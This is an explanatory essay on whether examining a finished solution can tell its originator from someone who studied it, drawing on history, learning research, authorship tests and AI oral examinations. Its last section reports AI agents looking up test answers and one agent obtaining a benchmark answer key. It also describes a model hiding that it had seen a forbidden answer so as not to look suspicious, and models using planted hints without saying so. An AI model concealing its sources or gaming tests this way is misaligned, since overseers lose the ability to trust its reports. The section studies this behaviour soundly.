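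*what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) describes a "slow growth law" under which a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. A deep object is strong evidence of a long computation in its past. But copying a file is fast, and the copy is exactly as deep as the original. The law allows this because the copier starts with a deep object. If the delivery firm found that its algorithm was deep, it could infer that someone had done a lot of computing, but not whether this was the first agent or the engineer.

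Many solutions do not show even this much. A short solution cannot be deep at a high significance level, because a program that just prints it is also short. Tartaglia's rule fits into a few lines of verse, and those lines would be the same whether its discoverer had needed one night or ten years.

### The cost of passing as the originator

The argument assumes that the recipient has studied the solution enough, which may not be true. In 1539 Cardano at first misread Tartaglia's rule, so almost any numerical problem would have distinguished him from Tartaglia. By 1545 a test requiring proofs would have favored Cardano. If originators passed such a test 60% of the time and recipients who had studied hard passed 90% of the time, a pass would lower the probability of origination from 50% to 40%. An examiner could try to test recipients before they have studied enough, but a recipient usually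 decides when to submit the solution and can study it first. There could be an exception to the argument, because searching for a solution may teach some things that studying it doesn't, such as which approaches are dead ends.

Research on AI-written text gives some idea of how large such differences can be and how easily they disappear. Schnell describes detectors that Jiang and colleagues built specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for university applicants. These detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly. But Schnell also describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues gave seven widely used detectors 91 essays by people writing English as a second language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, even though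 ChatGPT had now edited every essay.

At least some of these detectors were responding to predictable wording, which is common in AI-written text but also occurs in careful writing by people with a limited vocabulary. A single request to a chatbot was enough to change that wording. Sadasivan and colleagues found that paraphrasing can make AI-written text much harder to detect. So even an easily measured difference may not last once somebody tries to remove it.

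Making a received solution look like the recipient's own can take almost no effort, as when it only requires removing an odd variable name. When the examiner asks for explanations and changes to the solution, most of the effort lies in mastering it. This may deter recipients who want a quick reward from preparing, so that most recipients who take the test are unprepared and a pass is stronger evidence of having found the solution. But a recipient who makes the effort does master the solution, and learning a solution is often much easier than finding one, as it was for Cardano.

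### In principle and in practice

The argument can support a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that no test of the finished state, however long, can distinguish an originator from every possible recipient. The weak claim is that no test an examiner could practically give would distinguish originators from the recipients likely to take it.

For people, the strong claim is a conjecture about what study can achieve, but there is a more direct argument for it in the case of AI agents. A language model's answers depend on its weights, the text it is given, and chance. Suppose an engineer who has solved the loading problem writes out a long search for the solution, including dead ends, in the form in which an agent would see its own earlier work. The engineer gives this text to an agent that hasn't worked on the problem. Another agent built on the same model could in principle have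 produced exactly the same text by actually searching. If their tools and files also match, the two agents will answer every later question with the same probabilities, and an examiner who inspects their internal computations will find the same numbers.

The weak claim does not follow from this. An agent that finds only the finished algorithm has to invent the search on its own, and a perfect imitation may be possible but hard to produce. How well a test works in practice depends on how much time recipients have, what they stand to gain, and how much the examiner can ask. The weak claim is false where recipients are hurried or careless, as the 83% in the example shows. It could be true even if the strong claim were false, because a difference that takes 1,500 questions to detect would be of little use to the firm.

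## Does searching for a solution leave knowledge that studying it does not?

The delivery firm's first agent failed many times before it found its algorithm. The second agent studied the engineer's file, which contains only the method that works. If the first agent still knows about its failures, an examiner could ask about them, and the second agent would have to guess.

Someone who has searched for a solution knows which approaches failed and why. They may also know that a slightly different problem, such as loading parcels that cannot lie on their sides, is much harder. A person can learn the finished solution thoroughly without learning any of this, which is the best argument for a test that detects origination.

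### The value of knowing what fails

The AI pioneer Minsky (1994) argued in *Negative Expertise* that much of human knowledge is about what not to do. Expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist, stored almost all their knowledge as rules for what to do in a given situation. He thought this left out much of what makes someone an expert, because experts also know which lines of thought to avoid, often without noticing. His example is that when you decide to leave a room, you don't even think of jumping out of the window.

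American trade secret law can protect this kind of knowledge. The *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985) is a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for states to adopt. It defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The commissioners explain that this includes information with value "from a negative viewpoint", such as the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. A competitor who buys the finished product may be able to work out how it was made, but will learn much less from it about the methods the maker abandoned.

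An examiner faces two difficulties in using this knowledge as a sign of origin. The first is that knowing what not to do "never appears in behavior", as Minsky points out, because a person who avoids a mistake does something else. An agent that loads a van correctly looks the same whether it has tried the bad methods or never thought of them. The examiner therefore has to ask about failures directly, but Minsky doubts that experts can always report what their minds suppress. The second difficulty is that people can pass on a list of failures as well as a solution. The commissioners protect negative knowledge because a competitor could use it.

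### Producing an answer and receiving it

Psychologists have often compared people who produce an answer with people who receive the same one. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave some students a word, a rule and a first letter, such as "rapid", "synonym" and "f", and had them produce the word "fast". In the other condition, students read "rapid" and "fast" together. Across five experiments, each with 12 to 24 students, they remembered the words they had generated better than the words they had read. In the last experiment, they recalled 68% of the generated words and 61% of the words they had read.

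The difference can be much larger. *Larry Jacoby*, an appreciation of that psychologist's early research, describes a 1978 experiment in which people recalled about 57% of the words they had constructed from clues and 26% of those they had read. When they read words immediately before constructing them, they recalled only 47%, despite encountering each word twice. This supports the idea that searching adds to what people learn, since working out an answer may teach them less if they have just seen it.

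Remembering a word is very different from understanding an algorithm. *Retention of problem solutions (2000)* offers a closer comparison. It reports four experiments on people who solved problems and people who failed to solve them and were then given the answers. In the first two experiments, the solvers recalled their solutions almost perfectly after a week, far better than those who had been shown them. The solvers lost this advantage when the problem and its solution had no meaningful connection, which suggests that they had remembered well because they understood. However, being shown an answer involves much less than studying it until one can defend every step.

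Further study can also reduce the advantage. Slamecka and Graf had students go through the same list five times, and in the last two rounds recall of the read words began to catch up with recall of the generated ones. Waiting before the test may increase the advantage. *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found the benefit of generating an answer grows with the delay. Someone examining people might therefore do better to wait, but an AI agent that keeps the file can reread it just before the examination.

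Slamecka and Graf also asked 12 students which words they had generated and which they had read. Among the words they correctly recognised, the students identified the source 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So even people trying to answer honestly were wrong about the origin of about one in four of these words, in the same session they had seen them.

### How much the difference helps an examiner

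Researchers often report such differences as an effect size d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If the scores of originators and recipients form bell curves of equal width, the smallest average error an examiner can make from one score, with even odds beforehand, is

smallest average error = Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This is the error bound from total variation distance, applied to bell curves.

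*Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* compares meta-analyses of the generation effect, in which people remember words they produced better than words they only read. Bertsch and colleagues found an effect size of 0.32 when people had to recall the words without cues. At that size, an examiner using test scores to guess who had produced the words and who had read them would be wrong at least 44% of the time. McCurdy and colleagues found an effect size of 1.09 when people only had to recognise the words, which would lower the examiner's minimum error rate to 29%.

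Even these figures may overstate the advantage an examiner would find, because many of the experiments compare words that the same person has generated and read, whereas an examiner has to compare different people or agents. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* reports that the effect disappeared when separate groups generated and read the words. Pupil measurements showed that the generating group made more effort, but they remembered no more than the reading group. Slamecka and Graf did find an effect with separate groups in their first experiment, but McCurdy and colleagues' meta-analysis found that the effect tends to be smaller in such comparisons.

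### Failing first and learning afterwards

Research on productive failure uses whole problems and is more relevant to the question of dead ends. The learning scientist Manu Kapur developed this teaching method, in which students try to solve an unfamiliar problem before a teacher explains the underlying idea. They often fail, but the attempt prepares them for the explanation.

*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies of students who tried a problem before or after instruction. Trying first had an average effect of 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.51. Where teachers followed the principles of productive failure closely, estimates ranged from 0.37 to 0.58. By the formula above, an examiner would still be wrong about 43% of the time with an effect of 0.36.

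Tech & Learning's *Study* notes that trying first had no such advantage for second and fifth graders, and that teaching first works just as well for procedures such as calculating a standard deviation. Sinha says trying first helps more when students have to explain why a procedure works or apply it to a different problem. Both are part of mastery, and an examiner is likely to ask about them.

But both groups in these studies were taught the solution, and the students who struggled first usually had not found it, so the studies do not compare originators with recipients. A recipient could get the same benefit by working on the problem for a while before reading the solution. Cardano, for example, tried to find the rule for cubics before he asked Tartaglia for it. The benefit also does not seem to require working without help. *From problem-solving to sensemaking (2021)*, a meta-analysis of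 118 comparisons, found no significant difference between students who tried the problems with guidance and those who tried them without it.

### Remembering the search itself

An examiner who asks about dead ends relies on the solver to remember them. Ohlsson (1991), in *Memory for Problem Solving Steps*, tested how well people remember their own attempts at puzzles that involve pouring water between jars of different sizes. A computer recorded every move and questioned them as soon as they finished. Eight people took part in each of four experiments.

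In the first experiment, people went through their solution from the beginning and correctly said what they had done at 81% of the steps. Ohlsson realised that they might be solving the puzzle again instead of remembering, so in the second experiment he asked about the steps in random order, and people got 76% right. In the third, they were right 83% of the time about whether they had reached a particular arrangement of water. In the last, they were right 87% of the time about which of two arrangements had come first. These are good results, but the searches were short and the questions came immediately afterwards.

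People seem to remember failures better when failures are unusual. Patalano and Seifert (1994), in *Memory for impasses during problem solving*, gave 69 students thirty word problems and a minute for each. Afterwards, the students recalled 45% of the problems they had left unsolved and 33% of those they had answered. In two further experiments, in which unsolved problems were at least as common as solved ones, recall did not differ between the two. Failed problems are not the same as failed approaches to one problem, but almost every attempt in a long search fails, so there is little reason to expect any particular dead end to stand out.

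### A spot check on dead ends

Here is an invented example of a test that uses dead ends. The firm's first agent has a list of 10,000 candidate loading methods, and evaluating each one takes an hour of computing. The agent tries 400 of them before one succeeds. Every failed candidate either leaves too many parcels behind or takes too long to choose a loading. The firm keeps a private record of the results.

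The examiner picks twenty of the failed candidates at random and asks which fault each one had. The agent must answer all twenty questions within ten minutes, which is too short to run even one candidate, and needs 17 correct answers to pass. If it answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 17 to 20

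where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of twenty. An originator that remembers 95% of its results passes about 98% of the time. A recipient that has studied the successful algorithm can often work out what would be wrong with another, so suppose it guesses right 70% of the time. It passes only about 11% of the time.

If an agent is as likely as not to have originated its solution, a pass raises that probability from 50% to 90%. If only one agent in ten originates its solution, a pass raises the probability from 10% to about 51%. A pass here is much stronger evidence of origination than a pass on the earlier test of mastery, which provided almost no evidence when the agent was well prepared.

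The result depends heavily on how much the originator remembers. An originator that remembered only 76% of its results, as Ohlsson's participants did with their moves in random order, would pass about 26% of the time, and a pass would raise the probability of origination from 50% to only 71%. An AI agent with the whole search still in its working text might well remember 95%, but a person questioned a month later probably would not.

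It also depends on how much computing the recipient can do. If the examiner allows an hour instead of ten minutes, a recipient with twenty machines can run all twenty candidates and answer perfectly. The recipient could also run candidates before the test, without knowing which ones the examiner will choose.

| Who takes the test | Machine-hours used beforehand | Chance of a correct answer | Chance of passing |
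|---|---|---|---|
| Originator | 400 | 95% | 98% |
| Recipient that tosses a coin | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Recipient that has studied the algorithm | Almost none | 70% | 11% |
| The same recipient after running half the candidates | 5,000 | 85% | 65% |
| The same recipient after running every candidate | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Making the received solution look originated could therefore take up to 10,000 machine-hours, 25 times as many as the search itself took. With a thousand machines, the recipient could finish in ten hours. A recipient willing to do this could have found the algorithm honestly, since it is on the list, so forgery would make little sense unless computing were very cheap. If the recipient learned which 400 candidates the originator had tried, forgery would take 400 machine-hours, the same as the original search.

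### Learning about dead ends without searching

Someone given a solution can often work out from it which other approaches fail. Once they understand why the largest parcels go in first, they can see why starting with the smallest would waste space. Study can even reveal a weakness that the discoverer did not explain. Cardano, for example, found a cubic that Tartaglia's rule seemed unable to handle.

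Working backwards can still be slow. The commissioners consider reverse engineering, working back from a known product to the method behind it, a proper way to discover a trade secret. They add that someone who spends a lot of time and money on it can have a trade secret in the result. In *K-2 Ski Co. v. Head Ski Co.*, which they cite, the court held that an injunction should last no longer than the defendant would have needed to discover the secrets lawfully, by independent development or reverse engineering. An examiner similarly needs to estimate how long it would take to work out the dead ends without having been through them. In the example, the examiner can base this estimate on the hour needed to run each candidate.

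Recipients may also find published accounts of the failed approaches. Minsky compares warnings about bad ideas to signs near thin ice, and textbooks and research papers contain many such warnings, which learners can use. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction (2021)* compared students who tried to solve a problem before instruction with students who observed somebody else's failed attempts. Observers who already knew more gained more from the lesson that followed. A language model trained on thousands of accounts of failed loading methods could answer general questions about them without trying any. It would be much less likely to identify the fault the firm had recorded for one of 10,000 unpublished candidates.

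Some originators have few dead ends to describe. Minsky thought that creative problem solvers stand out because they need few trials to succeed, so the best of them may fail a test that requires a long list of failures. An AI agent can also lose its memory of dead ends if someone clears its working memory after the search. It still originated the solution, but it can only guess about the failures, like someone who was given the solution.

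Suppose that a fifth of originators always fail the spot check for one of these reasons. A pass still raises the probability of origination from 50% to 88%, nearly as much as before, but a fail now lowers it only to 19%, rather than to about 2%. The firm could reasonably take a pass as evidence that an agent had searched, but it should be slow to accuse an agent that fails.

Copying is a more serious problem. A recipient who gets the originator's notes along with the algorithm has all the dead ends too, so forging takes almost no time instead of thousands of machine-hours. The ten-minute limit doesn't help, because looking up twenty results takes seconds.

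A recipient may also have hit dead ends of its own. If the agent had tried 399 candidates without success and then found the working one in the engineer's file, it would pass the spot check as easily as if it had found the algorithm itself. Knowledge of dead ends is evidence that an agent searched, but it does not prove that the search produced the solution. Cardano, too, could have truthfully described his own failed attempts at the cubic.

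### When dead ends are good evidence

Dead ends are most useful to an examiner when they depend on accidents of one particular search. Anyone who understands van loading can explain why starting with the smallest parcels is a bad idea, but nobody can deduce from the algorithm that an agent wasted a morning on a candidate solution because one test van had the wrong dimensions in the firm's database. Such details barely help anyone understand the solution, so a recipient's only reason to learn them is to pass as the originator.

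The dead ends should also take a long time to recompute. A detail that depends only on the candidate, such as whether it runs too slowly, protects the test only if running the candidate takes longer than the examination. Faster machines would therefore weaken a test that relies on such details, even if no answers leaked.

Finally, the examiner needs a private record to check the answers against. Without one, a recipient could choose twenty bad candidates, run them, and claim to have tried them during its search. Rerunning them would confirm that they fail, but not when the recipient first tried them. The recipient must not be able to read the record or add to it, and must not have received the originator's notes from anyone else.

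If the firm has such a record, it has better evidence of the search than any answer the agent could give. The spot check can then help with the narrower question of whether the agent taking the test did the searching. This would matter if several agents had shared a machine and the record listed the trials without naming the agent that ran them.

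## What do examinations of people show about telling authors from those who studied the work?

The delivery firm could check an agent's account of its dead ends against a private record. A university seldom has such a record for a student's essay or thesis, so its examiners question the student. Their experience offers some evidence on whether questioning can distinguish an author from someone who has only studied the work.

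### What a viva certifies

In a viva voce, or viva, a candidate answers examiners' questions about work already submitted. The University of Sheffield's *The oral examination (viva voce)* gives two purposes for the viva in research degrees: to let examiners assure themselves that the thesis is the candidate's own work, and to give the candidate the chance to defend it. De Montfort University's *Oral Examinations (Viva Voce)* gives the same two. The University of Auckland's *Doctoral Oral Examination Procedures (2011/2016 PhD Statutes only)* lists authorship separately from command of the subject. The University of Otago says that examiners can establish whether the candidate fully understands the work and its wider implications.

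In *Examining the doctoral viva*, Poole surveyed and interviewed staff in education departments at 16 English universities and found contrasting views of the viva's purpose, value and reliability. British vivas take place in private, and according to *A study of the PhD examination*, this contributes to the view that examiners' judgements are highly individual. The privacy also makes it hard for anyone else to find out how often examiners are right about authorship.

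Examiners can ask for a detail (how many people took part), a reason (why the candidate chose this method) or a consequence (what would change if half the data were wrong). *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) explains that examiners at Oxford may also ask about the rest of the curriculum. The paper proposes an AI examiner for a narrower job, deciding whether a student wrote a given piece of work. Its instructions tell a language model to determine whether the student is the "genuine author" and to evaluate the answers for "depth, coherence, and accuracy". But someone who had carefully studied another person's essay could give answers with all three qualities.

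Companies also infer authorship from knowledge of the work. In *Your Plagiarism Checker Is Asking the Wrong Question*, Proctorio advertises a quiz that software generates from each student's essay and promises instructors, "If they wrote it, they know the answers." Even if that were always true, it wouldn't show that a student who knows the answers wrote the essay.

### Filling in the missing words

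Universities have turned to questioning students partly because they can no longer learn much from the text alone. A bought essay is original writing, so software that searches for copied passages finds nothing. Alin notes in *Detecting and prosecuting contract cheating with evidence* that this makes it hard to prove a case against the student. Essays from a language model raise the same difficulty. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) cite an experiment in which untrained readers did no better than chance at recognising text by GPT-3, an early language model, and brief training raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

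To measure how well questioning works, researchers need to know who wrote each text. Foltýnek, Kancko and Rychlý (2025), in *Authorship Verification Using Cloze Test with Large Language Models*, collected theses and essays from 23 friends, colleagues and fellow students. They took ten sentences from each document and removed one word from each sentence. Every participant tried to fill in the gaps in their own document and in at least one written by someone else. Authors supplied the right word 84% of the time and non-authors 27% of the time.

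How well the test separates authors from non-authors depends heavily on which words are removed. In two experiments from 1986, which Foltýnek and colleagues summarise, Standing and Gorassini removed every fifth word. Authors again got about 84% right, but non-authors managed 66% in one experiment and 59% in the other, because anyone can guess words like "the" from the rest of the sentence. Foltýnek and colleagues mostly removed nouns, and used a language model to pick words that ranked between second and twentieth among its predictions, which fit the sentence but are not the obvious choice.

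They then calculated how a ten-word test would perform if one student in ten had submitted somebody else's work. Their figures imply that, among 1,000 students, the test would catch about 90 of the 100 non-authors and wrongly flag one or two of the 900 authors. But they treated all authors as equally likely to remember their words. By the same arithmetic, an author who could fill in only 60% of the gaps on average would have a 17% chance of being flagged. Foltýnek and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for how long ago the authors had written their documents, and advise universities to combine the test with other evidence.

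The result also depends on how well the non-authors know the text. Foltýnek and colleagues do not report giving them time to study it. If studying the text let non-authors fill in half of the gaps, the same test would catch only 38% of them, and if it let them fill in 70%, the test would catch about 5%.

### Authors who fail

Quesnel and Stoesz (2025), in *How well do students know their writing?*, tried a commercial quiz called Auth+ in a third-year computer science course at a Canadian university. After submitting an eight-page paper, students had about three minutes to recognise their own sentences among their classmates', distinguish them from altered versions, and fill in missing words. The software flags any score below 75% for investigation.

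The study reports scores for 23 of its 24 student volunteers, and nine of them scored below the mark. Nobody knows for certain who wrote the papers, but most of the nine probably wrote their own. Even at 11.5%, the highest estimate of cheating that Quesnel and Stoesz cite, we would expect fewer than three cheats among 23 students, and people who outsource their work may be less likely to volunteer for a study of cheating. The scores correlated with how well students remembered a short passage about a bank robbery, but not with grades or with the signs of outsourcing that the instructor and graders had looked for.

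Chance may account for much of the failure rate. The scores are consistent with a six-question quiz that required at least five correct answers to pass. On average, students answered 78% of the questions correctly. If every student had exactly this chance of getting each question right, about 39% would fail, almost exactly the proportion that did. A longer quiz would reduce the effect of chance, but it would not help honest authors with poor memories. Students also complained about questions on passages they had quoted from other people.

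Authors can fail questions about the meaning of their work as well as questions about its exact words, though questions about meaning seem fairer. Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021), in *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, proposed that after a student's program passes its automatic tests, the system should ask the student how it works. They note that students may submit working code they do not understand because they applied a template without grasping it, found a solution by trial and error, or plagiarised. The student who used trial and error did find the solution, but might fail the questions just as the plagiarist would.

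*Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021) asked students in an online introductory course about the structure and execution of programs they had just submitted. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024), summarising later research, reports that some beginners write working programs but cannot answer simple questions about them, as does a similar proportion of students starting a second programming course. Students who repeatedly answer wrongly tend to have written their programs by tinkering. This research aimed to find gaps in understanding. A wrong answer is useful for that purpose whoever wrote the code, but it is much weaker as evidence of cheating.

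### Oral examinations by AI

Live questioning may work better than a fixed quiz because the examiner can follow up on an answer. It used to cost too much for large classes, but language models can now do it cheaply. Ipeirotis and Rizakos noticed that many students who submitted thoughtful written work could not explain a single decision in it when questioned in class. They used language models to conduct the final examination in a New York University course on managing AI products, with 36 students in late 2025 and 37 in spring 2026.

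Students spoke with a synthetic voice for an average of 22 minutes in the first group and 30 in the second. One AI agent asked about each student's own project, including its goals, choice of data and possible failures. Another discussed a case from the course. Three language models from different companies then marked each transcript, read one another's assessments and revised their marks. At full price, a half-hour examination with grading would cost about $3.40.

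The trial shows that this kind of examination is feasible, but it did not measure how many non-authors would be detected or how many authors would be wrongly accused. The models marked students on five things, such as problem framing and experiment design, but not on authorship. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say that students cannot improvise consistent answers about decisions in work they did not do, but they did not test this by examining known non-authors.

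Their results do suggest how a false accusation might happen. In the first group, 83% of the students who answered a survey found the examination more stressful than a written one, and only 33% found the questions clear. The AI examiner often asked several questions at once and interrupted students who had paused to think. After changes to the software, 63% found the examination more stressful and 78% found the questions clear. One international student said the difficulty was sometimes in speaking English under pressure rather than in knowing the material. An examiner who took hesitation as a sign of cheating could easily be wrong about such a student.

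The marks also depended on the examiner. On the first group's examinations, one model initially gave an average of 16.3 points out of 20 and another 13.0. The three models agreed exactly on 29% of the individual marks before reading one another's assessments and on 74% afterwards. Ipeirotis and Rizakos point out that this agreement shows consistency but does not establish that the marks are correct.

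### Non-authors who studied

There is good evidence that questioning can expose people who do not know the work they submitted. In Foltýnek and colleagues' study, non-authors did far worse than authors, and the students in New York gave themselves away in class when they could not explain their own decisions. The little evidence on whether questioning can also expose people who have studied the work suggests that it often may not.

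The most direct evidence comes from laboratory experiments that Quesnel and Stoesz describe briefly. They and their colleagues gave people the Auth+ quiz on their own writing, another person's writing or AI-generated text, and varied whether they could study the text beforehand. In the preliminary results, people who had studied work they had not written scored high enough to pass as its authors. Quesnel and Stoesz consider this a serious problem for the quiz as a test of authorship, although they note that these people had also learned something. They give no pass rates, so it is unclear how much study was needed or how many people still failed.

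A later trial, *Cognitive Detection of Authentic Student Authorship with AI* (2025), compared quizzes on students' own writing with quizzes on other people's writing they had memorised and on unfamiliar writing, where they had to guess. People from the company behind Auth+ co-wrote the paper. This is the right comparison, but the trial had only five students, too few to give a reliable detection rate.

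No one seems to have measured how often examiners in live vivas detect well-prepared non-authors. Questions about decisions might be harder to prepare for than a quiz on exact wording, because the examiner can keep asking for reasons. They might also be easier, because a good reader can often work out the reasons from the text without memorising it.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos are not worried about students who rehearse until they can answer arbitrary follow-up questions, because such students have, they say, "learned it". This is sensible for a course that aims to teach the material, and Foltýnek and colleagues note that many educators would tolerate unauthorised help if the student had learned what the course required. But it would not satisfy a doctoral examiner who has to confirm that the research is the candidate's own.

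### From students to agents

Some of the reasons honest students fail, such as nerves or having to speak in a second language, do not apply to an AI agent. An agent may also be able to perfectly recall any text it still has in front of it. This makes a missing-word test useless for the delivery firm, because both the agent that read the engineer's file and the agent that found the algorithm could fill every gap.

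An agent can also prepare much more easily than a student, so the detection rates for unprepared students are a poor guide to how often an examiner would catch an agent. A student who buys an essay probably wants to save time, and may not bother to study it. An agent can read a file, write hundreds of likely questions and practise answering them in a short time. If it has access to the model that will examine it, it can rehearse with that model too. This would help most if the examiner were predictable, as the one in New York was at first. It was instructed to choose at random among eight cases, but in the first week it chose the same one in six examinations out of seven. Ipeirotis and Rizakos solved the problem by having ordinary code make the choice.

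An examiner of agents also has advantages if the firm can save an agent's complete state and restart it. A student would tire before answering 1,500 questions, but the firm could start 1,500 copies of the agent and ask each one a single question, so that no copy learns from the others' questions. This could reveal even a small difference in pass rates. However, it would only measure more precisely how well this particular agent answers. An originator that answers slightly worse than most originators would still look like a recipient, however many copies the examiner questioned.

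The examiner can also return to any point in the conversation and ask a different follow-up question, or have a second examiner repeat the whole examination. A human candidate would remember the first attempt. Repetition would show whether a verdict depended on the examiner or on a chance choice of words, which is very hard to find out about a private viva.

Finally, the firm could run the experiment that is hard to arrange with students. It could set many copies of one agent to work on the loading problem and give half of them the engineer's file to study for as long as they liked. Any copies that found the algorithm without the file would be known originators. The firm could then ask both groups the same questions and count how many originators it wrongly accused and how many recipients it caught. The rates would apply only to that problem and that amount of study, and a recipient that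 prepared differently might still do better.

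## Do AI systems look up answers and then write a derivation?

After studying the engineer's file, the delivery firm's second agent could write an account of how it supposedly worked out the algorithm, without mentioning the file. This would be solution laundering, which means getting an answer from a source and then writing a plausible derivation that hides the source.

An agent might find the answer in a file on the machine where it works, on the web, or in memory, since a language model can reproduce material from its training. Looking up an answer becomes laundering when the agent presents it as the product of its own reasoning. An agent that reports finding the algorithm in the engineer's folder has hidden nothing, even if it adds a derivation to show that the algorithm works. Memory is a harder case, because a model may reproduce a solution without any sign that it came from its training.

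There is plenty of evidence that AI systems look up answers, and a fair amount that they use supplied answers without saying so. There is much less evidence that they deliberately hide this.

### Why a known answer makes a derivation cheap

Pierre de Fermat believed that 2³² + 1, or 4,294,967,297, was prime, but Leonhard Euler discovered in the eighteenth century that 641 divides it. Someone who tries the primes in order will fail 115 times before reaching 641. Euler proved that any prime factor must be one more than a multiple of 64, which reduces the failures to four, but the searcher has to know this theorem or discover it.

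Someone who has seen the answer can confirm it with one division and then work backwards to a proof:

1. Look for convenient ways to write the answer. It happens that 641 = 5 × 2⁷ + 1 and also 641 = 5⁴ + 2⁴.
2. Turn these into facts about remainders. On division by 641, 5 × 2⁷ leaves the remainder −1, and 5⁴ leaves the same remainder as −2⁴.
3. Raise the fact about 5 × 2⁷ to the fourth power, so that 5⁴ × 2²⁸ leaves the remainder 1.
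4. Replace 5⁴ with −2⁴. Now −2³² leaves the remainder 1, so 2³² + 1 leaves 0, and 641 divides it.

Every line is correct. A careful reader might wonder why anyone would start with 641, but the writer could claim to have tried 193 and 257 first.

Knowing the answer removes most of the search for a derivation. Suppose a derivation takes six steps, with ten possible moves at each step. Searching forwards from the problem could mean trying a million sequences. If the steps can also run backwards, someone who knows the answer can search three steps forward from the problem and three back from the answer, and look for where they meet. That requires about 2,000 sequences. Knowing the answer also makes mistakes easier to catch, since any line of reasoning that leads to a different answer must be wrong.

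Knowing the answer helps less with finding a derivation when the answer reveals little about why it is correct. Cardano had Tartaglia's full rule and still found its proof very difficult.

### Finding answers on the web

Web search is a good setting for studying how agents find answers, because a log can list every page an agent opened. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search the web over many steps before answering. They used six sets of medical and scientific questions and worked mainly with Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and written reasoning anyone can inspect. Sometimes the agent's search results only pointed towards the test, for example by listing a site that hosts test data. Sometimes it opened a page that had the wording or background of a question but no answer. The most serious leaks were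 pages that contained both the question and the correct answer.

On MedMCQA, an older set drawn from medical examinations, the agent opened a page containing the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. On the other five sets, the share ranged from about 1% to 8%. When the agent found the answer to a MedMCQA question, it was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% when its search results had only pointed towards the test. Finding the answer did not always help this much. On MedXpertQA, a harder set, the agent was right about 73% of the time after finding the answer, although this figure covers just 22 questions.

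In one example, the agent found the answer on a homework-help site partway through its reasoning, then abandoned the reasoning and gave that answer. This is clear evidence of looking up, but not of laundering, because the agent didn't invent a derivation. Another agent, Google's Gemini Deep Research, also visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another medical set.

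Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks can raise scores by up to 4%. The 4% estimate comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, and is uncertain. Their leak detector found explicit answers to only three of the questions, which could add at most two percentage points. The rest must come from weaker leaks, answers the detector missed, or differences between the questions.

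An agent may also look for the answers to a test. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, reports that the model recognised a web-search test called BrowseComp and obtained its answer key. Anthropic, the model's developer, later improved its detection of such cases and found 11 more problems, in a multi-agent version of the test, that the agents had answered by unintended routes. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still got eight right. So an agent that looks up an answer may have been able to find it by permitted means.

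### A hidden answer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the model behaves in tests, also describes a case of deliberate hiding. During internal use, an earlier version of the model was working on a question with a numerical answer, under instructions not to consult certain material, when it came upon the exact answer by accident. Instead of reporting this, it adjusted its submission so that nobody would suspect it had seen the answer.

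With a final-state test, an examiner would have had little reason for doubt. The evidence came from the model's written reasoning, which included text about how to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic's researchers also examined the numbers that the model computes internally as it produces text. They found patterns they associate with cheating and avoiding suspicion after the answer appeared, but no worrying patterns before it. This supports the view that the model came upon the answer accidentally but hid it on purpose. The internal evidence is less direct than the written reasoning because the researchers have to interpret what each pattern represents.

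Such behavior was very rare. Anthropic says that earlier versions of the model took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden, and then tried to conceal them, in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Its automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million records of work with Claude Code, its programming tool. It found no clear case in the final version.

These rates cover every kind of cover-up, so hidden answers must have been rarer still among the cases found. But they also include a lot of ordinary work with no forbidden answer to find, and Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in other settings. The delivery firm would want to know how often an agent hides an answer after finding one, which could be much more often than one time in 100,000.

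Training may affect cheating and concealment differently. Anthropic's researchers took records of work that had ended in misbehavior, cut them off just before the misbehavior, and let two versions of the model continue. One version had only learned to predict text, and the other had finished training. The fully trained version cheated more often but concealed things slightly less often. Because the records came from trained models, the comparison may exaggerate how much training increased cheating.

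### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Experiments with planted hints give a better idea of how often models use an answer without mentioning its source. Researchers add a suggested answer to a question and give it to a reasoning model, which writes out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. They then check whether the model adopts the suggestion and whether it acknowledges this in its chain of thought. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

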